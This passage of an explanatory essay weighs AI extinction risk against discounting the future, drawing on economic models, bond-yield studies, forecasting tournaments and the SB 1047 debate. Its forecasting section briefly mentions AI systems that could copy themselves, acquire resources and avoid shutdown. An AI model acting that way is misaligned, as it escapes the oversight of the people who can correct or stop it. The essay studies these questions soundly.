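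Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made the point about future people in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argued that earlier generations following the same reasoning would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and that humanity might not have survived. He also thought this reasoning poorly described how governments behave, since they plan for nuclear waste and climate change over periods much longer than a lifetime. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on such problems, and leave large debts to future citizens. He thought that concern for current citizens described government policy less inaccurately than equal concern for everyone who might ever live.

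Both descriptions allow for a middle position, in which governments count future people but discount them, as official cost-benefit rules do. For such a government, the best length of delay depends heavily on the discount rate, as the range from 13 to 69 years above shows.

Another objection is that people do not value their own lives the way the model assumes. Häggström expects that an ordinary person would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. Bostrom does consider that each extra year of life may be worth less than the one before. With a typical estimate from health economics, this would reduce the highest acceptable risk at a ρ of 3% from 44% to about 35%, a much smaller change than Häggström has in mind. For it to fall to 1%, people would have to place almost no value on living longer than they already expect to.

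Some people say that about 70 years is enough. Bostrom doubts that they would still think so if they and their friends stayed young and healthy. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study shows that old people in poor health still want to live, but not that they would risk everyone's death for several more centuries.

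Häggström also thinks that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and notes that Bostrom never mentions consent. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit made a related objection to the comparison with surgery, since patients normally decide for themselves whether to have an operation. Bostrom replied that patients need to know the risks and benefits before they decide, and that someone can work these out without claiming the right to decide for them. This is a reasonable defence of the calculation, but it does not settle which discount rate to use when one decision affects billions of people. At a rate of 3%, people with 10 years left to live and people with 60 would disagree about whether to accept any risk between 34% and 76%.

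Other critics questioned whether superintelligence is the only way to live much longer. They suggested anti-ageing research or cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would justify a longer wait, but noted that very few people have signed up for cryonics and that ageing research has been slow. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed up ageing research, which he saw as another reason to pause late rather than early.

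## Whether expecting extinction makes people discount more

Bostrom and Jones choose a discount rate and a risk of catastrophe separately. In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), Growiec and Prettner argue that the discount rate depends on the risk. People who come to believe that humanity may soon die out have less reason to give up anything now for the future, even money that might prevent extinction. If this is right, warning people about AI could make them less willing to pay for safety.

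### Why children offset one risk but not the other

In Growiec and Prettner's model, the only reason to discount the future is the chance that nobody will be there to benefit. Each year humanity dies out with probability M, the extinction hazard. If it survives, each person dies with probability m. Someone who cares only about their own consumption treats the two risks alike, because either would kill them. Their discount factor for one year is (1 − M)(1 − m), the probability that they will be alive to enjoy next year's consumption.

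Expecting extinction does make people discount the future more if they care about their descendants. If births in a family exactly replace deaths, ordinary deaths still leave somebody to enjoy what the family saves. The risk of ordinary death, m, therefore drops out, and the yearly discount factor is 1 − M, where M is the yearly risk of extinction. Having more children doesn't offset M, because extinction kills them along with their parents.

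Suppose m is 2.5%, which gives a person about 40 years to live. With no risk of extinction, a benefit ten years away keeps 78% of its weight for a selfish person and 100% for a dynasty. A 10% chance of extinction over the decade lowers those figures to 70% and 90%.

Expecting extinction makes people discount more because they don't know when it will come. If everyone knew that humanity would end in 2040, people would discount 2035 only for their own chance of dying before then, and would give no weight to anything after 2040. Growiec and Prettner also stress that the effect depends on the hazard people believe in, which may be far from the true one.

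They conclude that the greater the perceived danger of extinction, the weaker the incentive to prevent it. Less prevention then raises the danger further.

### The size of the effect

The next table converts a chance of extinction within ten years into a constant yearly hazard and shows how much weight a future benefit keeps if there is no other discounting.

| Chance of extinction within ten years | Hazard per year | Weight after 10 years | Weight after 30 years |
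|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10% | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 10% | 1.05% | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 20% | 2.2% | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 50% | 6.7% | 0.50 | 0.13 |

Someone who raises their estimate of the chance of extinction within ten years from 1% to 10% adds a little less than one percentage point to their discount rate. That is smaller than the gap between Stern's and Nordhaus's values for pure time preference. To reach the 7% rate in the American rules from extinction risk alone, they would have to put that chance at about 50%.

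Extinction risk explains even less of the impatience measured in experiments. Growiec and Prettner cite a review of such experiments in which the average discount rate was about 33% a year. If fear of extinction were the only cause, participants would have to believe that humanity had a 94% chance of dying out within a decade.

Growiec and Prettner offer their mechanism as one reason why societies spend too little on preventing catastrophes. But they also observe that governments make decisions as if the extinction hazard were roughly zero, in which case governments aren't discounting the future because of it. The mechanism therefore works better as a prediction of what might happen after people accept the warnings than as an explanation of why governments neglect the risk today.

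### Measures that lower the hazard

Growiec and Prettner allow one exception. If people believe that a measure will lower the hazard, they can approve it and lower their discount rate at the same time. This exception matters because the purpose of AI safety measures is to lower the hazard.

Whether the paradox holds depends on how the safety programme works. The table, a new calculation, compares the value of a ten-year programme when the chance of extinction over those ten years is 10% with its value when the chance is 1%. It divides the first value by the second, so a figure below 1 means that greater danger makes the programme less valuable. It counts only the years after the programme ends and gives each of them equal value before discounting. In the first three rows, the hazard returns permanently to its old level when the programme ends.

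| | Programme halves the hazard | Programme cuts the ten-year risk by 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| ρ = 1% | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| ρ = 3% | 7.5 | 0.8 |
| No danger after ten years, any positive ρ | 9.8 | 1.0 |

The top row is closest to Growiec and Prettner's model, which has no pure time preference. In that row, the paradox is strong for a programme that removes a fixed amount of risk, because the people it saves would face the same danger again in the following decades. The paradox almost disappears, even in that row, for a programme that halves the risk. With a ρ of 1% or more, the programme that halves risk is at least five times as valuable in the more dangerous world. If humanity faces only a single dangerous period, greater danger never makes prevention less valuable.

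Jones assumes that safety spending removes a share of the risk, while Shulman and Thornley assume it reduces the risk by a fixed amount. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth for AI.

The paradox still applies to ordinary long-term investments, such as pensions and railways, and to slow safety measures. At a 10% risk per decade, training researchers who will be useful in twenty years has a 19% chance of coming too late. The paradox also applies to measures that people don't expect to work, though there the obstacle is doubt about the measure rather than impatience. Growiec and Prettner speculate that the only remedy is to convince people that a particular measure, such as a pause in developing dangerous capabilities, would succeed.

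Their companion paper, *The Economics of p(doom)*, calls for immediate and substantial increases in spending on AI safety. That recommendation is about what would be best for society, so it doesn't contradict the other paper's prediction of how impatient people will be.

### Interest rates and AI timelines

If fear of extinction makes people save less, it should raise interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would be high if investors expected AI to transform the world soon. People have little reason to save for twenty years from now if they expect to be far richer or dead by then. When fewer people want to lend, borrowers have to offer higher rates. In the Ramsey formula, explosive growth raises g and the extinction hazard raises ρ.

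An earlier forum post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish illustrates the second effect. Suppose you think humanity has an even chance of dying out next year. If you borrow $10 at no interest, you repay it only if humanity survives, so you repay $5 on average. You would want to keep borrowing until the interest rate reached 100%.

They put published AI timelines into a simple model of the economy. In the model, transformative AI causes extinction with a probability of 15% and otherwise raises growth to 30% a year. Without any prospect of such AI, the model gives a 30-year real interest rate of 2.8%. The table shows how much different timelines add to that rate.

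| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The American real interest rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and real rates had never gone above 5% in the data Chow and his co-authors used. They inferred that markets were decisively rejecting the idea that transformative AI would arrive within ten years, and were not giving it high odds even within 30 to 50 years. If markets were instead wrong, investors could make a fortune by betting on higher rates.

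By March 2026 the 30-year rate had risen to 2.75%. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin called this the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. He still thought markets did not expect growth of 30% a year within the next two decades, but said it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expected 5% growth.

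The theory has better evidence for growth than for extinction. Using forecasts and bond yields from many countries, Chow and colleagues find that an extra percentage point of expected growth is associated with a real interest rate 0.2 to 1 percentage point higher. But expected growth accounts for at most 27% of the variation in real rates, and for 10% or less in most of their comparisons.

Chow and his co-authors rely mainly on studies of individual risk to predict how people would respond to the risk of extinction. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These people were responding to their own risk of dying. Growiec and Prettner's argument implies that the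 risk of extinction should reduce saving more, because people who expect only their own death can still leave money to their children. The closest evidence on extinction risk comes from surveys about nuclear war, and it is weak. In a comparison of 19 rich countries in the 1980s, people saved less where the fear of war was greater, but Chow and his co-authors give conflicting accounts of whether fearful people in the American studies saved less or more.

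### Bond yields when new models come out

A more direct test is how interest rates change when investors learn something about AI. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examine US government bond yields around 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to December 2025.

Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Chow and his co-authors' theory predicts the opposite if good news about AI makes explosive growth or extinction seem nearer.

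After a correction for the number of bonds tested, a fall this large over the 15 trading days on either side of a release would occur by chance about 4% of the time on one test and 8% on another. Over 30 days on either side, the fall was no longer statistically significant.

Taken at face value, the estimates imply that the average release lowered either expected yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction, or an economy so rich that money stops mattering) by about 0.1 percentage points. Björkegren (2025) notes in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that the total of these effects is puzzling. On the estimates in an earlier version of the study, the releases of 2023 and 2024 would together have lowered the yearly probability by three percentage points, so investors would have had to start with a probability of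 at least 3% a year, or about one in four per decade.

Björkegren also added releases of models whose weights anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama. Yields rose by about 0.1 points around those releases and fell by about the same amount around releases of other models, so the overall effect was roughly zero. Because the two kinds of model use similar technology, the movements are hard to explain simply as news about when powerful AI will arrive.

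Yields could also fall because investors expect faster growth. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, point out that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than government spending, which makes government debt safer. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points if investors fully took it into account. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University. In Maresca's model, AI that automates most work raises growth from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe loans falls almost to zero. One possible reason, which Andrews and Farboodi discuss, is that the gains go to people who own shares, while the households whose saving determines bond prices expect to consume less.

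### Why bond yields are weak evidence about doom

Even if the theory is right, expecting a boom would raise interest rates almost as much as expecting extinction. In Chow and his co-authors' model, increasing the chance that transformative AI causes extinction from zero to 100% moves the 30-year rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Low rates are therefore evidence about when investors expect transformative AI, but very little evidence about how dangerous they think it will be.

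A moderate fear of extinction would also be difficult to detect. If investors expected a 10% chance of extinction per decade and no change in growth, the real interest rate would rise by about one percentage point. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, find that the underlying American real rate has risen by about that much since 2020, which they mostly cannot explain. Their estimates of the rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points around AI releases, so AI news does not account for the rise. News about government borrowing accounts for about a fifth of it, and news from the Federal Reserve for none. A one-point change due to AI could easily go unnoticed among movements like these.

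Expecting a catastrophe that leaves survivors may even lower discount rates, because people who fear hard times save more as a precaution. Some AI catastrophes would be of this kind, leaving people alive but no longer in control of their future.

Markets may also fail to reflect a fear of extinction because few people can make money from it. An investor who expects extinction can bet against long-term government bonds, as the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has said he did. A fund holding bonds with an average life of about 20 years would lose roughly 60% of its value if rates rose by three points. But the bet pays only if other investors come to share the fear early enough for the investor to spend the winnings, so it pays nothing if extinction comes without warning.

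Chow and his co-authors reply that this requires both a very sudden catastrophe and investors who are slow to learn. They add that anyone who expects doom can borrow now and spend the money, perhaps on AI safety, whether or not other investors ever agree. But few people can do this on a large scale. A household cannot borrow for 30 years at the government's interest rate without collateral, and it still has to repay the loan if the catastrophe doesn't come. People who expect doom would also need a great deal of money to move the market for US government debt, of which private investors held about $17 trillion when the forum post appeared.

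### Beliefs about risk inside the discount rate

On this reading, an observed discount rate is partly a belief about probability. A person who refuses to pay now for a benefit in 2050 may be impatient, may expect to be richer by then, or may doubt that anyone will be alive to receive it. Discounting and doubt about the risk are therefore not fully separate explanations for neglect. But the more someone doubts the risk, the less they discount because of it, and a sceptic who thinks extinction very unlikely has almost no hazard in their discount rate. Someone whose estimate of the chance of extinction over ten years rises from 1% to 10% sees ten times as much danger, but adds about one percentage point to their annual discount rate.

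The overlap can cause mistakes when governments base their discount rates on market returns, as with the American 3% rate, which is based on the return on household savings. Suppose investors came to believe in a hazard of 1.05% a year and officials raised the 3% rate by about one percentage point to match. The weight of a benefit twenty years away would fall from 0.55 to 0.45. Like the British allowance for catastrophic risk, the extra point should not apply to a policy meant to prevent the catastrophe. Officials assessing an AI safety law would have to subtract the AI hazard from the rate, but they could not tell from bond yields how large it is.

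## How far forecasters disagree about the chance and date of an AI catastrophe

Careful forecasters disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is and when it might come. The best-known evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions up to about two years ahead, and 89 experts on AI and other global dangers.

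### The 2022 tournament

The organisers wanted participants to argue with each other as well as vote, so participants worked in teams through four stages, writing out their reasons and revising their forecasts. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, explains that good written arguments could win prizes. Rewarding accuracy was harder, because participants could not be paid after an extinction they had correctly forecast. For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts, and rewarded those who came closest.

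The table shows the median forecasts about AI.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

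The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was eight times the superforecasters', and their estimate of the chance by 2030 was 200 times as high. The superforecasters put over 90% of the extinction risk after 2050, and the experts put almost two thirds of it there.

Estimates also depend heavily on the definition of catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people who quote a "p(doom)", their personal probability of an AI catastrophe, mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. Lower thresholds give much higher numbers. In June, the University of Queensland (2026) reported on a study that counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. Experts in that study saw a more than 10% chance of catastrophe within five years from each of 18 kinds of AI risk, if nobody acted to reduce them.

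Four months of discussion in the tournament barely changed either side's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because events would not prove them wrong for decades. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

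Readers raised two further doubts in the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common. The wording of a question can also change the answers, since members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the organisers asked for odds instead of percentages. An Institute employee expected a weaker effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to thinking about probabilities, but nobody had tested this.

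### Sceptics and concerned experts work together

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes how the Institute tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and more of their time. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of the concerned group. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's views.

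The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy tiny for at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate contributed little to this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to how policymakers and the public had responded to AI.

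Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Different expectations about the next few years don't explain much of it either. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring them closer together. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of participants.

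The groups agreed that AI would probably become very capable. The median participant in each gave about a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking. But the sceptics expected AI's power over the physical world to grow slowly, because robots would lag behind, companies would take time to adopt the technology, and some important tasks would still need people. They also thought that killing everyone would be very difficult. The median date given for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the sceptics.

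The two groups behind these forecasts reasoned differently. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one reader suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because precedent supports the other side. Another replied that long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong, and that failing to persuade good forecasters is a bad sign.

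### Disagreement about when

The two groups' forecasts are much closer over a thousand years. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a collapse in life satisfaction.

| Period | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

Over the whole thousand years, the concerned group's median forecast was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%, so much of their disagreement about these outcomes is over when they will happen rather than whether they will.

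This makes the discount rate important. Suppose every bad outcome is equally bad whenever it comes, and each period's risk is spread evenly across its years. With no discounting, the two groups' figures in the table imply almost the same expected loss. At a 1% discount rate, the concerned group's expected loss is 2.7 times the sceptics', and at 3% it is about four times. Someone who gives harm in 2500 the same weight as harm today has little reason to care which group is right about the total risk, though the date would still affect how urgently to act.

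The two groups disagree much more about extinction this century. The concerned group gave a median chance of 12% that AI would deliberately wipe out humanity by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.02%. The sceptics' higher figures for later centuries also cover outcomes that most people would survive.

### When powerful AI might arrive

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. According to its report *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Across four tests of AI ability, the superforecasters had given the progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. In one of these tests, the International Mathematical Olympiad, AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters' median forecast for that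 date had been 2035, and the experts' 2030.

These results are a reason to distrust late dates for powerful AI, which are one of the sceptics' main grounds for expecting little danger this century. But they don't show that the experts are right about extinction. Across all the questions the Institute could check, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the more accurate participants were no more or less worried about the long run. Both groups also overestimated progress in some technologies, expecting green hydrogen to be cheaper than it was and far more carbon dioxide to be removed from the air.

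The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more recent forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), collected in April and May from a panel that the Institute surveys regularly. The survey defined AGI as a commercial AI system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

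AI progress may already be outpacing some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI system would be 80% reliable on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

Google DeepMind founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg expect AGI much sooner than the panel. In late 2026 Hassabis expected it within a few years, and Legg gave at least an even chance of "Minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning an AI that can do the kinds of thinking an ordinary person can. That is a lower bar than outperforming top professionals in every office job, which explains some, but probably not all, of the two decades between Legg's date and the panel's median. Hassabis and Legg know more about unreleased systems than most forecasters do, but their company benefits from high expectations.

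Individual forecasters also change their minds. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that during 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved their dates later, and that in 2026 they moved them earlier. In August, the project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved them slightly earlier again. Anyone who says the danger is too near for discounting to matter is relying on forecasts that can shift in either direction within a year.

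### Capability and catastrophe are separate forecasts

Someone can expect AGI soon and still think a catastrophe is unlikely. The panel's superforecasters expected AGI slightly earlier than the experts did but were more optimistic about its effects. About 70% of the superforecasters expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of the experts and 42% of the public.

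In another survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel estimated the chance of catastrophe under different scenarios of AI progress. This separates doubts about whether AI will become powerful from doubts about whether powerful AI would be dangerous. The organisers of the 2022 tournament also ran a follow-up survey in which they asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 then rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The gap between the groups narrowed only from ninefold to sixfold, so most of it came from disagreement about what AGI would do.

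Hadshar also reports forecasts for the same question with a date of 2200 instead of 2100. The superforecasters' figure triples to 3%, while the experts' rises only to 7%. As in the 2023 study, the group that sees less danger this century expects a larger share of the total risk to come later.

### Comparing the disagreement with the effect of discounting

Raising the discount rate from zero to 7% reduces the weight of a catastrophe 20 years away by a factor of about four. The tournament's experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of eight on the probability of extinction by 2100, and the two groups in the 2023 study differed by a factor of more than 150 on the probability of existential catastrophe. On these numbers, uncertainty about the probability seems to matter much more than discounting.

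But the factor of 150 partly reflects how the Institute recruited participants. It chose sceptics who had put the risk of extinction below 1%, and concerned participants whom it expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. The factor of four assumes a catastrophe in 20 years, a disputed forecast. The next table shows how the effect of discounting changes with the date of the catastrophe, counting from 2026 and assuming it comes in the year AGI arrives.

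| Year | Who might expect AGI around then | Fall in weight, 0% to 7% | Fall in weight, 3% to 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Legg | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 2039 | The earliest quarter of the experts' range | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 2050 | The experts' median | 5 times | 2.5 times |
| 2065 | The latest quarter of the experts' range | 14 times | 4.4 times |
| 2100 | Someone who expects very slow progress | 149 times | 17 times |

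The discount rate is irrelevant to anyone who accepts Legg's timeline and expects the danger to follow quickly, but it matters to someone who expects the danger in 2100, about as much as the gap between the concerned participants and the sceptics.

Forecasters who give low estimates also tend to give late dates, so discounting reduces the sceptics' figures most. The table below is a new calculation from the tournament's medians. It discounts each group's risk of extinction by 2100 back to 2022, spreading the risk evenly between the dates the organisers asked about.

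| Discount rate | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.38% | 3.0% | 8 |
| 1.5% | 0.19% | 1.7% | 9 |
| 3% | 0.10% | 1.1% | 11 |
| 7% | 0.025% | 0.44% | 18 |

Raising the discount rate from zero to 7% divides the superforecasters' figure by 15, which is a bigger change than replacing their median forecast with the experts'. At the British Treasury's 1.5% rate for health and life, discounting only halves the figure, and the disagreement about probability has a much larger effect.

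The value of a policy also depends less on the total risk than on how much the policy would reduce it, and the two sides can disagree even more about that reduction. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to imagine that, by 2030, most people who had thought carefully about the problem of aligning AI with human intentions agreed on a solution in principle. The median concerned participant would then lower their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs.

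The sceptics' median forecast would fall from 0.10% to 0.09% if an international pause in AI research of at least six months were enforced. If the pause itself caused that fall, the cut of 0.01 percentage points in the risk of death would be worth $340 billion to 340 million Americans, at $10 million a life and without discounting. If the danger lay in 2090, the pause would be worth about $51 billion today at a 3% discount rate, but only $4.5 billion at 7%. A sceptic who expects the danger late therefore has reason to reject an expensive pause both because it would reduce the risk so little and because the benefit would be heavily discounted.

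People who disagree widely about risk may still agree about policy. One of the sceptics in the 2023 study thought governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance. Participants in the 2022 tournament also agreed more about how to allocate resources than about risk. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among global dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share. By the end of the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear war first only when dividing $50 billion in an imaginary world with no existing spending.

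### Are the probabilities usable at all?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in July 2024 that governments should disregard these numbers (*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, AI as Normal Technology).

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster needs either relevant past cases or a reliable theory to justify a probability. An insurer can use the accident records of similar drivers. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they can extrapolate from thousands of smaller impacts and calculate the energy of a large one. AI extinction has no comparable record or theory, they argue, so forecasters rely on personal judgment, which they describe as feelings dressed up as numbers. They point out that in one forecasting tournament, the estimates of an expert in the top quarter and a superforecaster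 in the bottom quarter differed by a factor of at least 100.

Even a good track record is weak evidence that a forecaster can judge very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but rounds anything below 1% up to 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, showing that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts. Someone who routinely mistakes one-in-a-million dangers for 1% dangers could therefore have an excellent reputation. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, partly because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it.

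Hickman (2024) replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for rare or unique events can still be useful to policymakers. For example, policymakers can ask only whether the risk passes a threshold. Some thresholds are very low. The $10 billion of AI spending in Shulman and Thornley's package would pay for itself if it cut the risk by about 1 in 65,000, which is about a twentieth of the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk before 2050. A government could approve such spending without knowing whether the true risk is 0.1% or 10%, if it trusted the money to reduce the risk enough.

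Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a democratic government must be able to justify drastic measures, such as stopping AI development, to the public, and that a probability estimate without evidence behind it isn't enough. Such measures would place a large burden on people who don't share the fear, including companies and researchers who rely on openly available models. Narayanan and Kapoor compare an estimate without evidence to a prediction that aliens will probably land within ten years, which nobody would act on without asking for reasons. If a 1% estimate were enough because billions of lives are at stake, governments would also have to pay for protection against every other speculative disaster that somebody had given a small probability.

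The comparison with aliens is unfair, since several large companies are openly trying to build AGI and even the sceptics in the 2023 study expected very capable AI by 2100. But the objection about costs is serious. A low threshold can justify a research budget because the budget is small compared with the possible loss. Restricting AI development could cost hundreds of times as much, which would raise the threshold and make a good estimate far more important.

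*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests being more honest about ignorance by giving a range of probabilities. Its example is a die with one side that certainly has a star and three more that might, so the chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six. A government with such a range for AI risk could approve a measure that was worthwhile even at the lowest probability and reject one that was not worthwhile even at the highest. Many expensive measures would fall in between, because the lowest credible estimate of AI risk is close to zero and the highest is well above 10%.

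Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. Such policies have to be justified by their other benefits, so the decision to adopt them doesn't depend on the probability of catastrophe or the discount rate applied to it. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the existential risk. One reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it. The same reader thought that policies should also do more good than harm if the risk turned out to be high.

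## What opponents of AI safety laws have objected to

When Narayanan and Kapoor told governments to disregard extinction probabilities, California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent AI catastrophes. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill's opponents gave their reasons in public letters, so we can count how many thought the danger unlikely, how many thought it too far off, and how many had other complaints.

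### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 would have applied to AI models that took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down. It would also have had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the attorney general could have held developers liable if models they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation.

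Under the bill, critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon made with a model's help. It also included a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or a crime by a poorly supervised AI, that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. These harms fall far short of human extinction, and supporters of the bill thought they could happen within a few years. The law's costs and the protection it offered would both have recurred every year, so, as with Shulman and Thornley's pandemic measures, the discount rate would have made little difference to a cost-benefit test, which the legislature did not have to carry out.

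### Nine texts and their objections

The count below uses nine texts: the veto message by Newsom (2024) and eight letters that opponents sent in August 2024. The two letters from companies are by OpenAI (2024) and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had investments in nearly 100 AI developers. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote one letter, which the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published, and co-wrote another, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024).

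The other four came from lobby groups: the venture capital association NVCA (2024); the technology associations SIIA and CTA (2024); the industry group NetChoice (2024), with seven co-signers; and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024).

| Text | Risk unlikely or unproven | Law would not reduce it | Costs too much | Wrong level of government |
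|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom | no | yes | yes | no |
| Andreessen Horowitz | no | yes | yes | yes |
| NVCA | no | yes | yes | yes |
| House Science Committee Democrats | yes | yes | yes | no |
| NetChoice | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Lofgren and Eshoo | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenAI | no | no | yes | yes |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | no | no | yes | yes |
| SIIA and CTA | no | yes | yes | yes |
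| Total | 3 | 7 | 9 | 6 |

Nobody objected that the danger was too distant, or that future harms deserve less weight than present ones.

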